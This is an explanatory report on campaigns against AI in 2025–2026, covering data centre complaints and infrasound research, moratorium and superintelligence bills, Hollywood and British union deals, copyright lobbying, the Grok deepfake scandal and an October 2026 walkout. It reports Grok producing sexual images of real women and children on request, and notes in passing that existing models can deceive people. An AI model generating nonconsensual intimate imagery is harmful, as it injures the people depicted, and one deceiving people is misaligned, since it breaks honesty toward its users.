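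Research on whether data centres raise electricity bills has produced mixed results. *Data Centers in Virginia*, a 2024 study by the state legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, concluded that data centres were then paying their share of costs. But it estimated that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity costs by 2040, before inflation. In 2025 the independent monitor of PJM, the power grid that covers much of the eastern United States, attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost of a single year's capacity auction to existing and expected data centres. The grid uses these auctions to pay power stations to be available, and customers ultimately bear the cost. However, Ryan Wiser and colleagues found in 2025 that the states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 had tended to see smaller price rises. Most of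 that period came before the largest AI data centres, so the finding may not hold for the current boom.

Politicians in both parties take the complaint seriously. In February 2026 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make data centres get their own power supply. In September a Senate Democrat blocked another, House-passed bill on the subject because it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans from data center energy*. Politicians are responding to voters' concern, whether or not data centres caused any particular rise in utility bills. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up "almost every time".

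The complaint about water is weaker, although it is the one opponents make most often in press accounts, according to Heatmap. Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, which they must then replace. But Understanding AI points out that data centres use little water compared with factories, agriculture or leisure. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, or under 50 million a day. Farmers withdraw more than 100 billion gallons a day for irrigation. The Virginia study found that most of the state's data centres used no more water than a large office building.

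National totals can hide local problems with water supply. The Virginia study also found a few sites that used much more water than the rest, and one of these could strain the supply of a small town or a dry region. The people in Howell were right to ask how much water their site would need, but they could not work it out just from knowing that it was a data centre. A developer can choose a cooling system that recirculates its water, though such systems often use more electricity, which adds to the complaint about bills.

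### Noise and infrasound

Data centres make noise because fans and chillers cool the computers day and night, and because operators regularly test the diesel backup generators. The Virginia study found that about a third of the state's data centres were near homes and that some neighbours complained of constant noise, though it was rarely loud enough to damage hearing.

Noise can be harmful well below that level. The World Health Organization's 2018 guidelines for Europe link night-time traffic noise above about 45 decibels to disturbed sleep. Scientists know less about noise from data centres, but it is easy to see how a constant hum could disturb a neighbour's sleep. In *How data center noise is different from regular noise pollution* (Grumke, 2026), a St. Louis scientist who has spent her career studying sound warned about the noise that data centres could bring to the region.

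A separate complaint is about infrasound, which is sound below about 20 hertz (20 vibrations a second), roughly the lowest pitch that people normally hear. People can sometimes perceive it if it is intense enough, at around 80 decibels for 20 hertz and closer to 100 for 10 hertz. In The Star's *The cloud has sound* (2026), some residents said that a constant low-frequency vibration was ruining their health and homes, and a marcher in London in February raised the claim that infrasound from data centres causes paranoia.

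Campaigners are right that a data centre can pass a legal noise test while sending a lot of low-frequency sound into nearby homes, as the BL:UF's *The Noise Coming Off Data Centers Might Be Making Neighbors Sick* argues. Noise rules usually rely on a scale called A-weighting, which gives less weight to low sounds because people hear them less well. It subtracts about 30 decibels at 50 hertz, so a 70-decibel hum registers as 40, and about 50 decibels at 20 hertz. A 50-hertz hum is audible, however, and is not infrasound. The gap in the rules is a good reason to measure low-frequency noise properly, but it is not evidence that inaudible sound makes people ill.

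There seem to be few published measurements of infrasound in homes near data centres, so residents' exposure is uncertain. The best evidence on the effects of infrasound comes from research on wind turbines, where people living nearby have reported similar symptoms for years.

In the most thorough experiment, Nathaniel Marshall and colleagues (2023) had 37 noise-sensitive but healthy adults spend three separate 72-hour periods in a Sydney sleep laboratory. The participants were exposed to simulated turbine infrasound at about 90 decibels in one period, silent equipment in another, and traffic noise in the third. Neither they nor the staff knew when the infrasound was on. The infrasound had no detectable effect on sleep or any other physical or psychological measure, while the traffic noise worsened their sleep.

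In a Finnish study, Panu Maijala and colleagues (2021) tested people who believed that infrasound from wind turbines had made them ill. The participants could not tell which recordings contained infrasound, and did not find those recordings more annoying.

Fiona Crichton and colleagues (2014) tested whether expectations affect the symptoms people report during exposure to infrasound. They showed some of their 54 volunteers in New Zealand material suggesting that infrasound causes symptoms, and showed the others reassuring material. Everyone then had ten minutes of infrasound and ten minutes of sham infrasound. Those who had seen the warnings reported more symptoms during both, and the others did not.

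These results are strong evidence against the claim that infrasound from data centres causes paranoia, and there is currently no good reason to believe it. They do not rule out every effect, because three days in a laboratory is much shorter than years in a house, and a data centre's infrasound may differ from a turbine's. Crichton's experiment also suggests that campaigns warning of symptoms could cause some of them. Neighbours who feel ill may well be right to blame the data centre, because audible noise alone can ruin sleep and mood.

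### Bernie Sanders's moratorium

On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt to data centre construction. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), Sanders objected to "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" deciding the future of humanity. Ocasio-Cortez talked about surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electric bills. She introduced the House version on 24 June (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

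Under U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed laws meeting a list of conditions and expressly ended the ban. It would cover any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling that AI hardware typically needs. The future laws would have to ensure that:

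- federal officials approve AI products before release, to protect health, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity"
- workers share in the economic gains, and policies prevent AI from displacing them
- new data centres do not raise consumers' bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies and create union jobs
- affected communities can approve or reject a data centre.

Residents and people who want to slow AI could support Sanders's proposed halt to data centre construction for different reasons. Residents would get an immediate reprieve and later a veto. People who want to slow AI would get a limit on computing power, which companies need more and more of to train more capable models. They would also gain leverage, because the industry would have a strong reason to want Congress to pass safety laws.

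He drew on arguments from campaigners focused on extinction as well as from residents. The bill's findings quote the 2023 pause letter at length and cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. They also mention Hassabis's conditional support for a pause.

The bill would slow AI less than an actual pause. Companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have, and would presumably get more computing done in them with better software. The bill would also require approval before a product's release, so it might not cover a dangerous model that a company kept for its own use. A separate bill in September 2026 dealt with superintelligence directly.

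Before the midterm elections, in which Republicans lost their Senate majority, one forecaster quoted in Understanding AI put the moratorium's chances of passing at "less than zero". In November, Hawley urged his Republican colleagues to act on a moratorium before they gave up control, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Leading House Democrats also called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). President Trump supports data centres and could veto a bill, so a moratorium is still unlikely, but it now has prominent supporters in both parties.

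New York and Texas paused permits for large data centres in 2026. New York lawmakers thought their state's pause was too weak and had a stricter bill on its way to the governor in December (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

### When the project moves elsewhere

A local victory may do nothing to slow AI. After a developer withdrew a proposal for a data centre in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one in Stokes County, about a hundred miles north. The withdrawal gave Matthews residents what they wanted, but it shifted the problem to Stokes County and gave people worried about superintelligence a delay at most. If enough places refuse, companies may build abroad, as OpenAI is already doing in the United Arab Emirates.

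Sanders's bill combines a national ban with a prohibition on exporting AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. The export rule would do little for Howell residents, but without it the ban would push the same computers overseas and be much less useful to people who fear that AI could cause human extinction.

The two groups would also settle for different things. A developer could offer residents a remote site, quieter fans, recirculated water and a private power supply, which is roughly what Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require. Most of the complaints in Howell would then disappear, and the company could still train its next model just as quickly. Neighbours have reason to oppose a noisy data centre even if it only streams films, but a campaigner focused on extinction has no particular reason to oppose it.

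Local campaigners usually don't oppose the factories that supply data centres. Understanding AI cites a Wired journalist who observed that many factories making their servers and electrical gear face almost no opposition. These factories bring jobs, and a town that has just fought off a data centre may welcome a factory that supplies them.

Some local opponents have demands that go beyond a single site. Mahoney traces much of the current opposition to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from xAI's data centre and the lack of public oversight. Black environmental campaigners have long demanded a say in whether polluting facilities are built in their communities. This demand is close to Pull the Plug's complaint about who makes the decisions, and it would still apply if data centres turned out to use little water. PauseAI could support it too, but would have to accept that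 some communities, given a say, will vote as Harwood did.

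## Artists, unions and campaigners against image abuse

Actors and screenwriters, like residents fighting a data centre, can take their complaints to someone who needs their cooperation. A major studio can hardly make a film without the Hollywood unions, so it has a reason to bargain with them over AI. Illustrators whose pictures helped to train an image generator have no such leverage over the company that built it, and neither do women whose photographs strangers have turned into sexual images. Both groups have mostly turned to lawmakers.

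Artists, unions and campaigners against image abuse make narrower demands than a pause in AI development because they are concerned with specific harms. Pi and colleagues found that people directly harmed by an AI system usually seek a remedy, such as through a complaint or lawsuit, while unions often act before the harm occurs. Neither group necessarily needs AI development to stop.

### The Hollywood contracts

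AI was one of several issues in the 148-day strike by the Writers Guild of America (WGA) in 2023. The WGA's *What We Won* (2023) lists the union's demands next to the studios' offers. The union wanted a guarantee that nobody would use AI to write or rewrite scripts, use AI output as source material, or train AI on scripts written under the contract. The studios rejected all of this and offered annual meetings about technology.

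After the writers' strike, the studios accepted that AI is not a writer and that its output is not source material. A writer who adapts existing material usually earns less than one who invents the story, so without this rule a studio could have had a chatbot produce a rough story and then hired a writer to "adapt" it for less pay. Studios must also tell writers when material they hand over came from AI, and cannot make them use AI software. The writers did not win the ban they sought on using their work to train AI, but their union reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law already forbids it.

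The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, suspended its strike on 9 November 2023. The studios had agreed to get actors' consent before using their digital likenesses and to pay them for the use, according to *Actors Reach Accord on AI*.

Both unions negotiated new contracts in 2026 without striking. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) reported that the writers wanted payment when studios licensed their work for AI training, but the studios refused. The studios did agree to give the union written notice of such licences, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract* (2026). When the WGA (2026) announced that its members had approved the contract, it wrote mostly about health insurance and pay, and mentioned AI as a trend to monitor.

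Actors had a newer worry about synthetic performers, such as the AI-generated "Tilly Norwood", that are not copies of any one actor. People in the industry expected the actors' union to demand a "Tilly Tax", which would require a production using a synthetic performer to pay the union what a human would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reported that the studios would not consider it. The studios instead promised not to give a synthetic performer a role that a union member could play unless it brought "significant additional value". A producer must notify the union, bargain with it and show that a digital replica of a real, paid actor would not do as well. If they can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than a human would have earned.

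The contract does not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks this uncertainty will deter producers, as will a process he expects to take about a month. He may be right for now, but a few rulings in the studios' favour would weaken the deterrent.

The actors' and writers' contracts also bind only the studios, so they don't prevent AI companies from continuing to train better video models.

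### British performers and the fight over copyright

Equity, the British performers' union, saw that actors could put pressure on productions by refusing the face and body scans used to make digital doubles. In December 2025 it asked its film and television members whether they would refuse. Televisual's *Equity vote yes on possible AI strike* reported that 99 percent of voters said yes, on a turnout of 75 percent. About 5,800 of the 7,746 eligible people voted, far more than have joined any march on AI companies, though voting takes less effort than marching. The ballot was only indicative and gave no legal protection to anyone who refused a scan.

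Equity wanted producers and third parties to get performers' informed consent before using their data to train AI, according to Screen Daily's *Equity AI ballot*. Wiggin's *AI and the creative industries* (2026) reported that when the American actors approved their contract in June, Equity said it would "accept no less than the global industry standard", so one union's settlement can become the minimum that another will accept.

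In November Equity reached a three-year agreement with Pact, the producers' trade body. *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) described protections for digital likenesses and safeguards meant to "prioritise human creativity", a vaguer commitment than a rule on consent for training. The deal also included pay rises and at least 72 hours' notice for auditions that actors film themselves. Equity recommended that members accept it in a ballot that closed on 30 November.

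Most authors, illustrators and photographers are self-employed and have no studio to bargain with, so they campaigned over copyright law. In December 2024 the British government proposed to let AI developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Creators objected that opting out would be impractical and that the burden would fall on them. Only 3 percent of respondents to the government's consultation supported the proposal, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). Many of the 11,520 responses were based on template letters from campaign groups, so the figure reflects how well creators organised more than it reflects public opinion.

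In January 2026 five organisations, including Equity and the Society of Authors, published a report called *Brave New World?*. Together they represent more than 80,000 creators and performers, according to Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*. The Freelance's *Tell your MP now about the Brave New World of 'AI'* listed their five demands:

- consent before anyone uses a work
- licences instead of scraping
- ethical use of training data
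- accountability and transparency
- payment and respect for rights.

In the foreword, Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, called this "an existential moment for creators". She meant the loss of livelihoods and of the conditions for culture, not the end of humanity.

The campaign succeeded on opting out, which ministers dropped as their preferred option in the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* in March 2026. But they did not propose a law making companies disclose their training data, and they left licensing to the market for the time being. They promised to work on best practice.

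Disclosure is probably the creators' most important demand. British copyright law already gives them control over copying, but they can't enforce that control against a company if they don't know whether it used their work. Even with disclosure, enforcement would be hard when a company trains its models in a country with looser rules.

The creators prevented a change they feared but have yet to get the protections they asked for, and progress since March has been slow. At a journalists' union meeting in Parliament in June, the MP John McDonnell said "we're not getting very far in terms of firm legislative commitments", according to The Freelance's *ʻNo means no’* (2026). Phelan's petition for a legal duty to disclose training data, *Protect creators' rights*, had 10,463 signatures, about a tenth of the number needed for Parliament to consider a debate. In an October letter (House of Commons,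 *AI and copyright*, 2026), the chair of the House of Commons culture committee, Caroline Dinenage, asked which minister was in charge and when ministers would begin a consultation on digital replicas that they had planned for the summer.

### The animators at Annecy

On 12 June 2025, about 150people gathered outside the main venue of the animation festival in Annecy, France. They came from animation, video game, writers' and actors' unions in several countries, Animation Magazine (2025) reported. Lauri Sanders, who leads a Belgian animation union's work on AI, read out a statement from more than 20 organisations. The organisations wanted AI companies to train only on work whose authors had given informed consent, to pay creators fairly, and to let creators control how AI systems use their work and identities.

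The animators were already losing jobs after a streaming boom collapsed, and they blamed producers for seeing AI as an answer. Their statement also covered fabricated news, deepfake pornography, and electricity and water use, but did not mention extinction. They called generative AI "neither a tool, nor effective, nor cheap". A studio may well accept worse animation if it saves money, so the complaint about quality can be consistent with the fear for jobs as long as AI is cheap. If AI were neither effective nor cheap, it would be hard to see why producers would replace anyone with it.

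The demonstration had no obvious way to force a concession, because the statement called on lawmakers, producers and other creative workers, none of whom had to reply. The following year the festival showed *Danse Macabre*, a film Hisko Hulsing had made with AI. Cartoon Brew's *Annecy Defends Hisko Hulsing After AI Protest Disrupts ‘Danse Macabre’ Premiere* gives Hulsing's account that about 100 people walked out before the film started and some of those who stayed booed. The festival's artistic director, Marcel Jean, condemned the protest as a "witch hunt", according to Cartoon Brew's *Annecy Daily #2*. Moving from a general demand to a single film got the protesters more attention but made another artist the target.

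### Slop

Slop is low-quality AI-generated text, images or video that people publish in bulk. Many artists complain about slop and copyright together, but the copyright complaint is about the work used to train a model, while the slop complaint is about the quality and volume of what people publish with it. A company could license every picture it trains on and still help people flood a website with bad ones. It could also train on pictures without permission and produce excellent work, which would not satisfy the artists it had copied.

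People who object to AI slop are often readers, listeners or library users who have not lost work to AI. They object partly to its poor quality and partly to no longer knowing what to trust. Someone who picked up a book on wild mushrooms could once reasonably assume that a person had taken the trouble to write it. If anyone can generate such a book in minutes, readers have to check whether a knowledgeable person was involved.

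Platforms can deal with much AI-generated content themselves. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a sympathetic newsletter about opposition to AI, recorded bans on AI-generated songs at the music site Bandcamp and on AI art at Comic-Con. The library service Hoopla agreed to remove low-quality AI-generated books after journalists investigated. In June, IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) described scattered social media complaints growing into organised campaigns over concerns that included copyright and jobs.

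Opponents of slop often think that AI does poor work, whereas extinction-focused campaigners fear that it will become far too capable, which makes the two groups awkward allies. If models improve, complaints about quality might become less common and the animators' fear for their jobs more urgent.

### Sexual images made without consent

Around the beginning of 2026, users of X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs. Some of the images showed children. The Contentious Politics of AI Network recorded investigations by the European Union and two British regulators, a temporary ban in Indonesia and a police raid in France. Grok then made images only for paying subscribers. Critics replied that subscribers could apparently still make the deepfakes.

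British campaigners had been working against image abuse for years. The End Violence Against Women Coalition, the group Not Your Porn, the magazine Glamour and the law professor Clare McGlynn ran a campaign called Stop Image-Based Abuse. They worked with a woman known publicly as Jodie, who had found sexual deepfakes of herself online. They wanted the law to punish people for making such images, not only for sharing them. Parliament created this offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025, but ministers had not yet brought it into force when the Grok scandal broke. It took effect in February 2026, and the campaigners then pressed for court orders that would make platforms take images down.

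Kidron had tried and failed to use the same bill to make AI companies disclose their training data. That proposal may have failed where the new offence succeeded partly because it would have cost the companies more. Disclosure would have exposed them to claims from thousands of authors, while the new offence applies mainly to individuals who make or request images, so companies could accept it without changing how they train models.

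The scandal also led to demands on the companies. By March the British government had said it would extend its online safety law to AI chatbots and require platforms to remove abusive content within 48 hours, according to the Contentious Politics of AI Network. India set a limit of three hours for unlawful AI content. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 had already made it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images and gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a 48-hour removal process. Victims, including teenagers whose classmates had made fake nudes of them, had campaigned for the act. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the media personality Paris Hilton responded to the scandal by seeking a law that would let victims sue.

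The campaigners deserve credit for only some of these changes, since the images caused outrage by themselves. But the British offence was ready to use because the campaigners had already persuaded Parliament to pass it.

Unlike the artists' demand, the victims' demand could not be met with payment. An illustrator might license a drawing for a fair price, but Jodie wanted nobody to make the images at all. But xAI could block sexual images of real people and keep training more powerful versions of Grok.

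### The New York nurses' strike

In January 2026 about 15,000 nurses went on strike at hospitals in New York City. They belonged to the New York State Nurses Association, which has about 42,000 members. AI was one of the issues, along with staffing, health benefits and violence at work. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reported that the nurses reached agreements at every hospital involved and won AI safeguards in their contracts for the first time.

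The nurses' strike was not mainly about AI, but a staffing rule can protect jobs from AI without mentioning it. If a contract requires a minimum number of nurses per patient, a hospital can't use new software as a reason to employ fewer. The nurses also had more leverage than illustrators do, because a hospital is affected immediately when they stop work.

### Why few of them ask for a pause

Unions have a practical reason not to demand a pause in AI development when they bargain with employers. A hospital or film studio does not train frontier models and could not stop anyone else from doing so. If a union held out for a pause, its members would lose wages over a demand their employer can't meet.

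The British creators also took care not to seem hostile to AI. When they launched *Brave New World?* in King's Cross, their message was that "this is not about rejecting technology", according to Creative Boom's article of the same name. Phelan used nearly the same words in his petition. This makes their demand easier to accept for a government that wants AI investment, but harder to combine with a call to stop frontier research. Licensing could further divide creators from campaigners who want to stop that research, because creators who earn royalties from training would benefit financially if it continued.

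A settlement can also remove people from a protest. The Hollywood contracts last four years instead of the usual three. The studios proposed the longer term for stability, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a walkout had never seemed likely and that only about 19 percent of eligible actors voted. Such contracts normally rule out strikes while they last, so two of the best-organised groups of workers with grievances about AI have probably given up striking, their strongest means of pressure, until 2030.

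Some unions have still joined alliances after winning a contract. In 2024, less than a year after its strike, SAG-AFTRA urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. So did the National Organization for Women, an American feminist group. The bill's co-sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which warns that AI could cause human extinction. The governor vetoed the bill. National Nurses United, the nurses' national affiliate, later became a partner in Irreplaceable's walkout, after the New York nurses had won their safeguards.

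Groups focused on extinction risk have also approached campaigns against image abuse. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute joined a coalition that wanted to make companies throughout the "deepfake supply chain" liable, including model developers. During the Grok scandal, Sky News interviewed Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, about the risks of AI. The interview gave ControlAI an audience but is not evidence that deepfake victims support its aims. Liability is a more promising basis for an alliance, because it would compensate victims and make companies more careful about what they release.

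The creators' demand for consent could also slow AI if a government enforced it strictly. The UK government has acknowledged that frontier models need billions of pieces of training material, and asking every owner first would take a long time. Paying into a collective fund would be much quicker. Campaigners focused on extinction risk would therefore prefer creators to insist on consent, but many creators might reasonably accept payment instead.

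## The national walkout of October 2026 in the United States

On 20 October 2026, nurses', climate and women's groups backed a national walkout to "freeze AI" alongside campaigners who fear human extinction from AI. Six weeks earlier, staff at the leading AI companies had begun issuing unusually blunt public warnings about their own work.

### The September warnings

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, announced his resignation on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but did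 not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. He said he was leaving the industry.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance of that happening within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

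Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and PauseAI had put a similar one on placards since 2023. But this time it came from the person responsible for work on the problem at a leading company, who was agreeing with a colleague who had just quit over it. Coxon's post had 104 million views within about a day, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so the number of people who read it will be much lower.

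Others soon joined in. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote on 10 September that AI might kill everyone and "we need to slow down". Two days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. This went further than his remarks at Davos in January but stopped short of calling for a pause. On 14 September Sam Altman named losing control of the future to AI as one of two ways progress could go very badly. Stop the AI Race responded with its march to San Francisco's City Hall, and PauseAI and Pull the Plug later held marches in London.

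### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had announced a bill on 3 September, before Coxon resigned. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar published the bill's details on 23 September.

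*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. In their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who break the rules and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

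Unlike Sanders's earlier bill on data centres, this one would restrict training itself, and would also cover a model that a company never released.

The bill's definition of superintelligence also covers AGI, because it includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. If Brockman was right about Astra, OpenAI may have released a product that the bill would permanently ban. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" characteristics. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. Existing models can deceive people, so the effect of that clause would depend heavily on how the new department interpreted it. Casar said that the bill would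 not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI and said "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risk, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

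Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry sets its own rules based on its tolerance for risk. His reply is a good argument against voluntary promises, but it does not address the worry about China. The bill would require the government to seek a worldwide ban, but the American pause would not depend on one. Donald Trump said that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If he was right about the lead, the country could probably pause briefly without losing it.

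### Why harm-focused groups started to mention extinction

In 2023 ethics researchers had treated talk of extinction as hype that made the companies' products sound powerful. That charge was harder to make against Coxon, who had given up his job, or Hubinger, whose admission that Anthropic had no plan reflected badly on the company. Sceptics could still think both men were sincerely mistaken, but harm-focused groups no longer had to assume that anyone who warned of extinction was promoting a product.

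They could also use the industry's warnings against it. On 14 September the digital rights group Fight for the Future published a statement titled *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen had already called the industry's behaviour hypocritical. It argued that if the threat was serious enough for companies to demand urgent government action, it was serious enough for binding rules and independent oversight of those companies. A group can make this argument without deciding whether AI could kill everyone, because the public needs protection from what the executives are building if they are right, and has another reason to distrust them if they are exaggerating.

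This change began before the September warnings. In April, vanden Heuvel (2026) quoted Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's call to halt data centres until the country could deal with "the existential harm AI poses to our society". Later that month, Sanders brought American and Chinese experts to the Capitol to discuss uncontrolled AI, and a writer for the progressive site Common Dreams praised him for putting the issue "inside progressive politics". By late August, Irreplaceable was accusing executives of building "a doomsday machine". The warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei gave such groups better quotations and a reason to act quickly.

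The campaign is unlikely to have raised the risk of extinction because of its popular appeal. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety. The research found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

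Progressive groups also pressured candidates before the midterm elections. Guardrails Action warned them that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026).

### Irreplaceable and its plan

Irreplaceable, a New York non-profit that had launched publicly about two months earlier, organised the walkout. Its team includes climate, civil rights and labour organisers, as well as people who had worked on progressive election campaigns. It was still building that team when it called the protest, and in August was advertising for an organising director, an operations director and a digital manager.

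On its recruitment page, Irreplaceable says it wants federal policy that protects everyone's freedoms, ensures that everyone benefits economically from AI, and prevents "superintelligence that poses existential risks to humans and the planet". A harm-focused group could share the first two aims. The third is as ambitious as anything PauseAI wants, although it leaves open whether some superintelligence might be safe enough to allow.

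Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out a schedule for the next few years:

- 2026: recruit people who are already angry about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and AI's effect on children
- 2027: bring workers, parents, teachers, nurses and faith leaders together with labour, consumer, child safety and climate organisations to agree on a federal agenda
- 2028: press every candidate to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown"
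- 2029: push a new president and Congress to legislate in their first hundred days
- 2030: have binding rules in force by 1 January.

None of the grievances in the first stage is about superintelligence. Catastrophic risk comes up only at the end, when Irreplaceable wants Congress to draw "a hard line" against it. The organisers evidently expected to recruit people over present harms and then ask them to support laws against both those harms and catastrophic risk.

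The schedule would be reasonable for a campaign on labour law, but it is slow for anyone who agrees with Hubinger about the next decade, and far too slow for a campaigner who expects extinction within two years. It also includes no freeze or walkout. Yet in October Irreplaceable was demanding a freeze "now", with a coalition it had not planned to convene until 2027. The September warnings probably explain much of why Irreplaceable moved faster than planned.

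### The partners

Six days before the walkout, Irreplaceable listed 18 partners, and two days later it listed 22.

| Kind of group | Partners |
|---|---|
| Climate and environment | Sunrise Movement, Climate Defenders, Food & Water Watch, Campus Climate Network |
| Labour | National Nurses United |
| Women's | Women's March, UltraViolet |
| Youth | Gen-Z for Change, Voters of Tomorrow, Blue Future |
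| Consumer | Public Citizen |
| Community organising and racial justice | Make the Road States, Popular Democracy in Action, New York Communities for Change, 18 Million Rising |
| AI | Stop the AI Race, Evitable, Humans in Control |
| Other | Everyday People, Schools Drop ICE, Generation Common Good, Center for Organizing |

Schools Drop ICE, which opposes immigration enforcement in schools, is one of the Sunrise Movement's own campaigns, so the list has slightly fewer separate groups than it appears to. It includes only one labour union. PauseAI US is not on the list, but Stop the AI Race and Evitable are, and both oppose the race to superintelligence. Humans in Control, which organises support for AI safeguards, had chosen Jon Warnow as its executive director in August. Warnow is a climate campaigner who co-founded 350.org. People like him may partly explain why climate and AI safety groups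 could work together at such short notice.

The partners work on many issues, but most are plainly progressive and none is conservative. In April, Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute had told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. Bannon's and Beck's followers would have found little in the list of partners to attract them.

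### Careers, backyards, privacy and lives

In the main slogan on its walkout page, Irreplaceable lists what people will not sacrifice for AI companies' profits: "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives". "Careers" appeals to students and workers, "backyards" to neighbours of data centres, and "privacy" to opponents of surveillance. "Lives" covers extinction, but it could also appeal to a parent whose child died after talking to a chatbot, or to someone living beside a polluting power plant. People can agree with the slogan without sharing all four complaints, because each one is against AI companies.

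Below the slogan, Irreplaceable attributes the claim about extinction to others: "The people building AI say it could kill us all." It then says directly that the companies are already stealing work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and surveilling communities. A reader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction can still accept the whole passage, because executives and researchers did say that AI could kill everyone.

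Blaming profit unites the coalition, but it fits the fear of extinction less well than the other fears. A hospital might not replace nurses with software if there were no profit in it, but someone who thinks nobody knows how to control a superintelligence would be just as afraid of one built by a government or a charity.

### What the freeze would stop, and until when

The walkout's demand was a halt to AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules for how companies build and use it. *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), a sign-up form for a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that recruited organisers a week beforehand, gives the clearest condition for ending the halt. AI development would stop "until a plan is established for safety, public oversight, and shared benefits."

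A plan is a weaker condition than a law, and much weaker than the regulator with staff and powers that the Sanders–Casar bill would require before development resumed. The form does not specify who would write the plan, who would judge whether it was good enough, or which systems the freeze would cover. "AI development" could therefore mean training the next frontier model or updating a hospital's scheduling software.

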